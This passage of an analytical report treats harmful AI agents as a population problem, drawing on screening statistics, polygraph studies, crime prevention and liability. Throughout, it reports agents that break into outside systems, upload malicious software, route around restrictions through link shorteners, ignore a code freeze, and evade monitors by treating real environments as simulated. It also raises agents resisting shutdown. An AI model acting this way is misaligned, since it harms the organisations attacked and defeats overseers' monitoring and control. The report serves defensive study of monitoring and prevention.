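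Other critics worry more about the remedy. Bostrom argues that stabilising a vulnerable world would require much stronger policing and global governance, and describes a system in which everyone wears a device that records them constantly. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that this thinking leads to surveillance of the whole planet and pre-emptive policing. They also object to treating an uncertain risk as an immediate threat, because this can justify emergency powers with no clear limit. A powerful group could then pursue its own interests in the name of humanity.

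Hanson similarly fears that extreme scenarios lead to bad policy, and he criticises Bostrom for saying little about the dangers of stronger governance. Bostrom acknowledges this omission and says any overall judgement would have to include those dangers. These objections are good reasons to be careful about stronger governance, but they don't show that the world is safe from a single successful attacker.

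### What would decide the matter

It would be most useful to know how much harm one agent could do before anyone stopped it. If an agent can spend at most $500 and its owner's bank can reverse the payment, the share of harmful agents is a reasonable guide to the danger. If it could release a pathogen or disable a national power grid, even one failure might be unacceptable. The potential harm could grow quickly as owners give agents more access and agents become more capable, even if the agents' values stay the same.

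How far a harmful act can spread depends on how quickly defenders respond. In the opening burst of the print-server attack, the agents broke into about 25 organisations a minute. At that rate they would have reached all 395 victims in about 16 minutes, so a security team that took an hour to respond would have been too late. Even a fast response may not be enough if the attack comes before the flaw can be fixed. Ezra and Zhang report that attempts to exploit two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before a fix was available.

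Sharing flaws with each other or with the attackers can also make defenders less effective. Suppose ten agents check every action, and each misses half of the harmful ones. All ten will miss about one harmful action in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but half if they run on the same model and make the same mistakes. They may also sympathise with the agents they are supposed to stop, as many agents in the Hugging Face incident did with their peers. But sharing the attackers' model can help defenders search for software flaws, because they are more likely to find the same ones. Defenders might therefore do best to use the attackers' models for that search, and different models to judge other agents' behaviour.

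## Screening a large population for rare harmful agents

Before defenders can stop a harmful agent, they have to find it among the harmless ones. If harmful agents are very rare, most of the agents a test flags will be harmless, even if the test is very accurate.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose 100 out of ten million agents have a harmful disposition, and a developer screens them all with a test that has 99% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The test flags 99 of the harmful agents and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flagged agents are harmful.

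That 1% is the test's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. Bayes' rule gives a formula for it. Let *h* be the share of agents that are harmful, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. A randomly chosen agent is both harmful and flagged with probability *hs*, and both harmless and flagged with probability (1 − *h*)*f*. The positive predictive value is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

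positive predictive value = *hs* / [*hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*]

With the same test, it depends heavily on how common harmful agents are:

| Harmful agents in ten million | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,900 | 91% |

When harmful agents are rare, reducing false positives helps much more than increasing sensitivity. Raising the sensitivity from 99% to 100% in the first row would add one correct flag. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in 100,000 would remove 9,900 false flags and raise the positive predictive value to 50%.

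A larger population increases the workload but doesn't change the positive predictive value. If the developer screened a billion agents with the same share of harmful ones, each screening would produce about a million false flags.

### What a second test adds

The developer could give the roughly 10,100 flagged agents a second test. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags 98 of the 99 harmful agents and only about ten of the 10,000 harmless ones. About 91% of the agents that both tests flag are then harmful.

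The gain is much smaller if both tests make the same mistakes. An agent that checks its owner's network for weaknesses, for example, may look suspicious to any test. The table varies the chance that the second test also flags a harmless agent that the first one flagged:

| Chance of repeating a false flag | Harmless agents still flagged | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 10 | 91% |
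| 1% | 100 | 49% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% |

The second test also can't catch the harmful agent that the first one missed, because that agent never takes it. The developer could give every agent both tests and investigate any that fail either. That would cut the expected misses from one in 100 to one in 10,000 if the errors were independent, but it would roughly double the number of false flags. If both tests tended to miss the same agents, the developer would get the extra false flags without finding many more harmful agents.

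Anthropic found such a blind spot when it tested monitors on its known incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one, which worried the company most. They would have missed it because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Another monitor that relied on the same reasoning would probably make the same mistake. The filters on Claude Fable 5 that block cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents originally reported, and the filters that check autonomous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two of them.

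Human reviewers often serve as the second test, and they make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged flawed training environments, some of which rewarded cheating. In some cases, reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Spies and polygraphs

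The US Department of Energy had a similar problem when it used polygraphs, or lie detectors, to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. It asked the National Research Council to review the evidence. The resulting report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), gives an example with 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes that the polygraph would rate a random spy as more deceptive than a random loyal employee 90% of the time, which is generous for this kind of screening. The outcome then depends on how suspicious a reading must be to count as a failure:

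| | Set to catch most spies | Set to avoid false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 5% |

The first setting puts about 200 loyal employees under suspicion for every spy it catches. The second lets eight of the ten spies pass, and colleagues may trust them more afterwards. The council called this trade-off "an unacceptable choice". In its example, one employee in 1,000 is a spy. If only one agent in 100,000 were harmful, finding it with the same accuracy would be much harder.

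A developer can question an agent, but the answers may depend on when and how the developer asks. Anthropic paused copies of the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers soon after it had committed to uploading malicious software, but in about 15% by its 250th action. In another comparison, it acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked in the usual way and 27% when told that its answer was a private note.

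### When screening is worthwhile

A test can be accurate and still not be worth using on a whole population. In *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), written for the World Health Organization, Wilson and Jungner proposed ten criteria that doctors still use:

1. The disease is an important health problem.
2. There is an accepted treatment.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
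4. The disease has a recognisable latent or early stage.
5. There is a suitable test.
6. The population finds the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the disease develops from its latent stage.
8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding cases is reasonable relative to medical spending as a whole.
10. Screening continues over time instead of happening once.

The biggest gap in screening agents is probably that we know too little about how a harmful disposition develops into harm. A mild warning sign can be too common to be useful. In Jiang and Colditz's simulated workplace, 36% of agents probed beyond their task at least once. If one agent in 100,000 were harmful and every harmful agent probed, only about one in 36,000 probing agents would be harmful.

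Developers also need an agreed policy for responding to flags. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. An internal team had seen an agent use the board a month earlier. But on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. A more sensitive tool would not have helped, because this one had already flagged the activity.

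Flags can be worth acting on even when their positive predictive value is low. Suppose stopping an evaluation costs $10,000 and failing to stop an attack costs $10 million. Staff should then stop the evaluation whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.1%. If each flag has a 1% chance of being right, they should act on all of them, even though about 99% of the stops will be unnecessary.

Continued screening matters more for agents than for most diseases, because a model update can make last month's clean result out of date. Screening could also be unacceptable to customers, because it may involve reading their private messages and files.

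### Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts

In September 2026, after finding the four break-ins described earlier, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

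The first stage selected a group of transcripts in which this kind of harm was more likely, without trying to identify the harm itself, much as doctors might screen only people over 50. If it kept all seven harmful runs, it raised their frequency from one in 69 million to about one in 1.3 million. If the second stage had a 0.1% false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 9,200 of the 9.2 million remaining transcripts, which people could check in about 1,500 hours at ten minutes each. Without the first stage, it would wrongly flag about 481,000 transcripts, which would take about 80,000 hours to check.

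The disadvantage is that the second stage cannot detect harm that the first stage filters out. An agent that sabotaged files inside a closed network might leave no web address in its transcript. The clean result therefore applies mainly to harm that involved the internet.

The July scan missed the fourth incident for a different reason. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. A more accurate test for harm would not have helped in July, because nobody had applied it to those transcripts.

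A scan's overall sensitivity is the product of its coverage and the sensitivity of each stage. If a scan covers 90% of the harmful runs, the first stage keeps 95% of those, and the second recognises 90% of the ones kept, the scan finds only 77% of all harmful runs.

### Why a clean result doesn't measure sensitivity

A scan may find nothing new because there was nothing to find or because it missed something. The September scan found the four known incidents again, but this is only weak evidence that it was sensitive. A scan with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four 5% of the time. Using 47% as a lower limit also assumes that the known incidents are typical, and they probably aren't. They all happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

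Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second batch. The estimated total is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of marked fish in the second. The same method can estimate how many incidents two scans missed. Anthropic's July scan found three incidents and its September scan found four, including those three, so the estimated total is 3 × 4/3 = 4, which suggests that no others exist. But the method assumes that the two catches are independent. Both scans relied on AI to look for the same kind of incident, so both could miss harm that the AI doesn't recognise, and the estimate would not include it.

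A developer could test the scan more directly by hiding 100 staged break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many it finds. If it found 90, its sensitivity to staged break-ins would be about 90%. Its sensitivity to real ones could still be lower, because testers can only stage the kinds of harm they have thought of.

### Screening agents or screening actions

Developers can screen agents for a harmful disposition, or they can screen what agents do for signs of harm. For a test of given accuracy, the base-rate problem hurts the screening of actions far more, because even harmful agents mostly do harmless things. Suppose the ten million agents in the opening example each do 7,300 tasks a year, and the 100 harmful ones do harm in one task out of 1,000:

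| | Screening each agent once | Screening every task for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases screened | 10 million | 73 billion |
| Harmful cases | 100 | 730 |
| Correct flags | 99 | about 720 |
| False flags | about 10,000 | about 73 million |
| Positive predictive value | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

However, tests of actions can often be much more accurate than tests of dispositions, because there is little to check about a disposition until the agent acts on it. A monitor can compare an action with the agent's permissions, and a reviewer can check whether a file has been deleted. False flags on actions are also usually less disruptive, since holding one payment until the owner confirms it interrupts less work than shutting down the agent.

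Several flagged actions together can also be good evidence that an agent is harmful. Suppose a better monitor wrongly flags only one harmless task in 100,000. If the developer investigated every agent with at least five flags in a year, it would find about 85 of the 100 harmful agents and probably no harmless ones. This assumes that false flags occur at random. If some harmless agents do unusual work every day, they could easily collect five flags each.

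But an agent would usually have to do harm several times before it received five flags. If a single act could cause an irreversible catastrophe, the developer would need to block it or detect the agent's harmful disposition before the agent acted.

When agents share a configuration, developers can test the configuration instead of each agent. In the earlier example, one out of 1,000 configurations was risky, and each had 1,000 agents. If the developer ran the test from the start of this section on every agent, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 agents, but if they ran it on every configuration, it would wrongly flag only about one. Half of the flags would be right either way, but the developer would have far fewer to investigate if they tested configurations.

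### Delay

A scan after the event can't prevent the first harmful act, and the victims may learn of its findings late. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during training and evaluation. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that OpenAI discovered this in August but told the Australian authorities only in September, through a general email address. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that Australia's prime minister said officials had learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened. A faster scan would have led OpenAI to discover the breaches sooner, but it would not have shortened the delay between discovery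 and notification.

Delay matters more in a larger population because more agents can repeat the harm in the meantime. In the earlier example of ten million agents with a shared flaw, a fix that took a month allowed about eight more harmful acts after the first. If the developer took seven months to notice the problem, as Anthropic did with its January incident, about 58 more harmful acts would occur before work on a fix could begin.

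Checking only a sample saves time but makes rare harm easy to miss. Before the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If seven of 481 million transcripts show serious harm, a random 1% sample has a 93% chance of missing all of them.

### The cost of looking

*Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its investigation in early October. At that rate, a month would cost about $15 million. The company was using AI to search 50 petabytes of data. The article credits the news outlet Business AM but gives no source for the cost, so the figure is less certain than Anthropic's counts of its own transcripts.

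By then, OpenAI had contacted more than 100 organisations about possible attacks. Kitson notes that this doesn't necessarily mean their systems were compromised, because OpenAI notifies organisations whenever it detects a potential weakness. Some will therefore investigate false alarms, but victims are less likely to go months without a warning.

The cost of finding each harmful case depends on the positive predictive value. If a person takes an hour to review each flag, at $50 an hour, screening ten million agents costs about $5,100 per harmful agent found. Screening all of their tasks costs about $5 million per harmful act found, because there are about 100,000 false flags for each correct one. If an AI reviewer first dismissed 99.9% of the false flags and kept all the correct ones, at one cent per flag, the cost would fall to about $6,000 per harmful act found. This is a good reason to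 use AI for the first review, but the saving would be much smaller if the AI reviewer made the same mistakes as the original monitor.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could run an investigation on this scale. It also points out that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when the company knows about it. A developer that never looks for incidents could therefore have fewer to report than one that searches carefully, even if its agents do more harm.

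### Agents outside any developer's view

Screening transcripts works only if someone keeps the transcripts and lets the screener read them. The transcripts Anthropic describes came largely from its own tests and training, so the September scan didn't cover most of the work that agents do for customers. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually have no record of what agents do on other people's computers. The few hundred agents that attacked print servers in August ran on an open-weight model.

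Harmful agents may be especially likely to run outside a developer's view, because people who want to avoid monitoring can choose where to run them. Suppose 100 of ten million agents are harmful, and developers can screen eight million agents, including 40 of the harmful ones. Even a perfect test would find only five harmful agents per million screened. It would miss the other 60, which are among the two million agents developers cannot screen, where the prevalence is 30 per million.

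Organisations that agents interact with can still screen the actions that reach them. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security firms, which install new packages in isolated environments to check for malicious code. The firms could check the package without knowing who or what had uploaded it. But such checks also carry a risk, since the credentials Mythos 5 exploited came from one of these firms' scanners.

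## Preventing harm across the whole population

Screening is meant to find the few agents most likely to do harm. In 1985 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called this approach the "high-risk" strategy and contrasted it with a "population" strategy, which lowers everyone's risk. A doctor uses the high-risk strategy when giving dietary advice to patients with high cholesterol, while a government uses the population strategy when it gets food companies to use less saturated fat.

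### Removing the riskiest agents or making all of them safer

Suppose 10,000 of a million agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of committing a harmful act in a year, and the other 990,000 each have a one-in-10,000 chance. The riskier group should commit about 10 harmful acts and the rest about 99. Removing the riskier group would prevent about 10 of the 109 harmful acts, or 9%. Cutting every agent's rate by a fifth instead would prevent about 22, or 20%.

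Rose gave a similar example from Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 or over had by far the highest risk, but they had only 1% of all births and 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, but they had about half of the affected babies because they had most of the births.

The ranking reverses when a few agents cause nearly all the harm. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* makes this point about disease: the high-risk approach can be more efficient when many cases arise among people at high risk. The table varies how risky the riskiest 1% of agents are:

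| Risk of the riskiest 1%, compared with the rest | Harm prevented by removing all of them | Harm prevented by removing half of them | Harm prevented by cutting every rate by a fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 9% | 5% | 20% |
| 25 times | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 100 times | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 91% | 45% | 20% |

If screening finds only half of the risky agents, removing the ones it finds prevents as much harm as the general cut only if risky agents are about 66 times as risky as the rest.

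Sometimes the risky group is easy to find. In the earlier example where one agent in ten still ran on Claude Opus 4.5, moving those agents to Claude Mythos Preview would prevent about 75% of the failures. Nobody would have to screen for those agents, because developers know which model each customer uses.

Rose thought the two strategies seldom compete, but he gave priority to controlling causes that affect everyone. One reason is that the high-risk strategy never ends, because each generation includes new people at high risk. The same applies to agents, since owners launch new ones every day.

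Another reason is that comparing individuals can miss a cause they all share. Rose wrote that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies of who got lung cancer would suggest it was a genetic disease. Similarly, if every agent has open internet access, comparing harmful agents with harmless ones might point to unusual instructions, but it could never point to internet access. Investigators would need to look at agents without that access.

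### The prevention paradox

A measure can do a lot of good across a population but almost none for each member, which Rose called the prevention paradox. In the example, cutting rates by a fifth lowers an ordinary agent's yearly chance of a harmful act by one in 50,000. If the precaution costs $1 per agent per year, an owner could reasonably skip it. But using it on all million agents costs $1 million, or about $46,000 per harmful act prevented, which is well worth paying if a typical act does $100,000 of damage.

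The prevention paradox is probably worse for agents than for people. Someone who gives up smoking at least protects their own lungs, but an agent's owner may be paying to protect strangers.

A small side effect can also cancel such a small benefit. Rose cited a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 per year. If a new safety filter caused a serious failure in one in 40,000 agents, perhaps by blocking an urgent message to a hospital, it would cause 25 harmful events among the million agents and prevent about 22. Because of such side effects, Rose wanted better evidence of safety for measures that add something new than for those that remove a harmful exposure. Taking away a permission that an agent doesn't need is closer to removing an exposure.

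### Reducing opportunities

Situational crime prevention makes crimes harder to commit without trying to change the people who might commit them. For example, the European Union required new cars to have an engine immobiliser, which prevents a car from starting without the right key. *The engine immobiliser* estimates that the device reduced car theft by 40%, after allowing for thieves who switched to cars without one. It averted one theft for every 34 cars fitted with it, at €50 per car, so each averted theft cost about €1,700. Most owners therefore paid for a device that never stopped a theft, and the rule worked partly because they had no choice.

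The closest equivalent for agents is to give them narrow permissions by default. An agent that pays invoices might be allowed to pay only approved suppliers, and need a person's confirmation for any payment over $1,000. An agent that tests software might have no connection to the public internet. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists access to more tools than a task needs as a possible cause of incidents.

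Such limits should carry over from people to agents better than most crime prevention does, because they don't depend on the agent's goals. But the system has to enforce them; putting them in the instructions isn't enough. In Anthropic's break-ins, the agents had internet access, although according to the prompt there was none.

Car immobilisers have been in use for decades, but the evidence for agent safeguards comes mostly from developers' own tests. The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured with ChatGPT's usual safeguards came from several changes at once, so it doesn't show the effect of narrower permissions alone.

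### Concentrating on places and repeat offenders

*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviews 65 studies of police concentrating on "hot spots", the few street corners and buildings where much of a city's crime occurs. Of the 78 tests in these studies, 62 found noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small, and smaller still in the randomised trials.

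Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, argue that the usual statistic made the effect look too small. That statistic, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two groups by how much their members vary, and the result depends on how researchers turn crime counts into rates. They instead compared the percentage change in crime at targeted places with the change elsewhere. Across 60 tests, crime at targeted places fell by an average of 16% relative to crime elsewhere, compared with 8.1% by the older method. If hot spots account for half of a city's crime and police could cover all of them equally well, the city's total would fall by about 8%.

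For agents, the equivalent of a hot spot is a configuration or a kind of task that produces many harmful acts. Monitoring could concentrate on tasks where an agent has live access and no permitted way to finish. A developer can also withdraw a configuration entirely, which police can't do with a street corner. In the earlier example where one configuration out of 1,000 caused all the harm, withdrawing it would prevent all of that harm, provided that its users didn't switch to something equally harmful.

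Police can also concentrate on particular people. In focused deterrence, officials and community leaders typically meet gang members or repeat offenders, tell them exactly what will happen if the violence continues, and offer help such as job training. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) reviewed 24 evaluations, 19 of which reported at least one noteworthy reduction in crime. The average effect was moderate, and programmes aimed at gangs had the largest effects. However, none of the evaluations was a randomised trial, the more rigorous ones found smaller effects, and only three concerned high-risk individuals.

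The comparable measure for agents would be to suspend a configuration after its first serious harmful act and restore it only once someone has corrected it. This prevents harm by removing the agent, as prison does. It is much less clear whether suspension would also discourage other agents.

### Where deterrence may not carry over

Deterrence works when people expect to lose more from a crime than they gain. They have to know about the punishment, care about it, and remember it when they next have a chance to offend. An agent that starts every task from the same state can't remember being shut down, and its million copies won't learn about the shutdown unless someone tells them or trains the model on it.

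Agents may also not care about things that people fear losing, such as money and freedom. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that making them care could backfire. An agent that values its own money might put its finances ahead of its owner's interests, and one that values its freedom might resist being shut down, which would weaken one of the main ways to stop it. Shutting down an agent can also be expensive if it does important work.

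*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) is more optimistic, arguing that legal penalties could deter a competent agent with its own goals, whether or not it has anything like feelings. This seems plausible for an agent that runs for months and needs money and computing power to continue, but the argument is still theoretical.

Telling an agent the rules can help even without a threat, but the effect of Anthropic's reminder to Mythos 5 weakened within three turns. Focused deterrence also relies on direct messages, but gang members can usually remember the meeting where they received them for longer.

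### Does the harm just move elsewhere?

A common objection to reducing opportunities for crime is that offenders will go somewhere else, which criminologists call displacement. But crime can also fall in nearby places that the police didn't target, perhaps because offenders don't know where the extra patrols end. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, examined 102 evaluations and concluded that crime displacement is uncommon and, when it occurs, usually smaller than the gains. Displacement appeared in 26% of 574 observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers 43 studies of larger areas and also finds that displacement is uncommon.

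*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from the British security research centre CREST, reports more mixed results. Of 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55%) found some sign of it, and 30 of the 33 that looked for diffusion found it.

The 55% and the 26% conflict less than they seem to, because the first is a share of studies and the second is a share of observations. Guerette and Bowers' evaluations had an average of 5.6 observations each. If each observation had an independent 26% chance of showing displacement, about 82% of evaluations would show it at least once. A measure can also succeed despite some displacement. If it prevents 100 crimes in one place and causes 40 elsewhere, there are still 60 fewer crimes overall.

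Most of this research concerns crime that moves to another location. CREST also describes offenders who change their methods, targets or type of crime. After tighter security at the port of Rotterdam, for example, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking.

With agents, the greater danger is probably that they will switch methods, as Claude agents did when they used link-shortening services to get around a restriction. A burglar who finds a locked door may give up because trying the next house takes effort and adds risk. An agent can try hundreds of alternatives with little effort or risk, so the finding that displacement is usually modest may not hold for agents that persist with an impossible task. Owners can also cause displacement by switching to a model with fewer restrictions.

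### One update for every copy

A developer that runs its own model can change every agent on it within hours. A single update might therefore be enough to cut every agent's rate of harm by a fifth, without a million owners having to agree. Prevention is slower in medicine, where doctors have to persuade patients one at a time, and on the roads, where safer cars replace older ones only gradually.

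A bad update can spread just as fast. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Ezell and colleagues, changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may together have contributed to the problem. The following month, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues classify both as system factors, which are faults in how a developer built or configured the AI and can cause a whole class of incidents.

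These were chatbots, so the immediate result was bad text. The same kind of mistake in a model that runs ten million agents could cause bad payments or deleted files in many places at once.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives an update to a small group of agents, waits, and expands the group if nothing goes wrong. Software companies have long done this with ordinary products.

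Releasing an update to fewer agents at first limits the harm they can do before the developer reacts. Suppose an update causes one harmful act per 100,000 agent-days, and the developer takes three days after the first one to notice it and withdraw the update. If ten million agents have the update, they will commit about 300 more harmful acts in those three days, compared with about three if 100,000 agents have it.

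Each stage also provides evidence about how large the next one can safely be. The table applies the rule of three to a release that grows tenfold each week, as long as no harmful act occurs:

| Week | Agents with the update | Upper limit on the rate by the end of the week | Harmful acts per day at the next stage, at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 23,000 agent-days | about 4 |
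| 2 | 100,000 | 1 in 257,000 agent-days | about 4 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2.6 million agent-days | about 4 |

The fourth stage deploys all ten million agents. At every step, the number of agents rises about as fast as the upper limit falls, so the developer never risks much more than four harmful acts a day. Going straight from 10,000 agents to ten million would risk about 430 harmful acts a day.

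A staged release can also be a randomised experiment if the developer picks the early group at random instead of letting enthusiasts volunteer. Suppose 100,000 agents with the update commit 30 harmful acts in a week, while 100,000 without it commit 10. If the update made no difference and the acts were independent, the updated group would commit at least 30 of the 40 only about once in 1,000 times. Changes in use and reporting make ordinary incident counts hard to interpret, but they can't easily explain this gap, because both groups work in the same week under the same reporting rules.

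The numbers in the table are valid only if someone notices each harmful act promptly and agents fail independently. A flaw with a trigger that hasn't occurred yet could pass all three stages and then affect all ten million agents at once. If a single agent could cause a catastrophe, even the first group may be too large.

Delaying an update prolongs harm when the update fixes an existing flaw. If the flaw causes 10 harmful acts a week, the three-week delay allows about 29 that an immediate release would have prevented. A developer might therefore skip the stages when turning off a dangerous tool but keep them when retraining the model, which is more likely to have unexpected effects.

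### Copies that no developer can update

None of this works for open-weight models that people run on their own computers. If 20% of agents run on copies that the developer can't reach, even a perfect correction leaves 20% of the harm. If those agents are three times as risky as the rest, it leaves 43%.

Users copied deepfake tools thousands of times on GitHub before any authority could act. The risk that Abraham and colleagues estimated rose sharply in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data. Uber, by contrast, immediately suspended all its autonomous driving after a fatal crash in 2018. It could do this because it controlled the whole fleet.

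Abraham and colleagues also found that risk fell significantly after TikTok introduced a deepfake policy in August 2020, but that later international declarations and laws had no effect or seemed to make matters worse. This is only weak evidence for acting through services that many users depend on, because deepfake incidents were still rare in 2020.

For agents, those services could include payment companies, code repositories and the data centres that rent out computing power. Chan, Ezell and colleagues propose in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that data centres look for customers running large numbers of agents, since such deployments use a lot of computing power and are hard to hide. A single agent on a home computer would escape notice, but it would add little to the total harm.

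### Identifying agents

A service that wants to refuse a dangerous agent, or a victim who wants compensation, first has to know whose agent it is. In 2024, Chan and colleagues suggested that agents carry an identifier when they make a purchase or send a request to a website. The identifier could link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the available tools, any previous incidents and the people responsible. If a bank saw an agent running a scam, a regulator could use the card to find the company operating it and have that company investigate the agent or shut it down.

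Identifiers could also help governments estimate how much agents do in high-risk settings, if services counted the requests from identified agents. Governments need this missing total to turn counts of incidents into rates. But detailed records of an agent's activity also reveal details of its user's life, and Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could abuse them for surveillance. They offered these ideas for further study, not for immediate use.

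Even with identifiers, it may be difficult to tell which agent did something. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that launches 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. The copies bring in agents from other companies, and months later the FBI arrives because something in the group has used a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thick" identity, which separates the agents into lasting units with stable goals, from "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human and is enough to hold owners responsible.

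### Incident reports and outside investigations

Public incident databases seldom explain why an agent did what it did. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports state the exact model version and the tools involved, and that developers keep three kinds of records for investigators:

- logs of the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions
- documentation of the system and of recent changes to it
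- details of what each tool did

Such records could help separate value divergence from error. In the Replit case, the agent's reasoning might show whether it overlooked the freeze or noticed it and went ahead. The answer wouldn't be certain, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision.

The records also have to be kept long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules, and it kept nothing for some customers under special agreements. If a customer's agent broke into a system and nobody noticed for seven months, as happened in Anthropic's own tests, a 30-day log would already have been deleted.

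Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Under a draft of the accompanying code of practice, reports would also include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. These requirements help explain individual incidents, but unlike California's mileage reports for self-driving cars, they don't provide the denominator needed to calculate an incident rate.

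Outside investigators can check conclusions that a developer might prefer not to reach or publish. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have the best data but poor incentives to share all their findings, while regulators could compare incidents across companies but may lack the expertise to analyse them. They suggest giving investigators secure access to the version of the model involved in an incident, so they can re-create what happened. The METR and Redwood Research inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows that outside investigations are feasible, and its limits show why such access matters.

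### Liability

Making owners pay for the harm their agents do could overcome the prevention paradox, provided victims can identify the owners often enough. In the earlier example, a $1 precaution lowered an ordinary agent's yearly chance of a harmful act by one in 50,000. If a harmful act costs $100,000 and the agent's owner has to pay, the precaution saves the owner an average of $2 a year, so it is worth buying. But if victims can trace only a quarter of harmful acts to an owner, the saving falls to 50 cents and the owner has no financial reason to buy the precaution.

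An owner's incentive to take the precaution also depends on whether they can pay for the damage. Someone with only $10,000 to lose would save an average of 20 cents a year by taking it. A developer usually has more money and is responsible for many more agents. If it were liable for all one million agents, spending $1 million on the precaution would save it about $2.2 million in damages.

Arbel and colleagues want liability to reach the agents as well. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", owned by humans and run by AIs, that could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A digital certificate would show which actions were the corporation's. Damages would come out of the money and computing power that its AIs need, so they would have a reason to obey the law and to keep out AIs that might not. The proposal relies on agents caring about resources, which *Governing AI Agents* considers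 hazardous. An AI that wants to protect its corporation's money might hide harmful acts instead of avoiding them.

Liability is least useful for the worst harms. No company could pay the damages from a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so liability gives companies too little reason to prevent one. For those harms, limits on what agents can do have to be in place before release.
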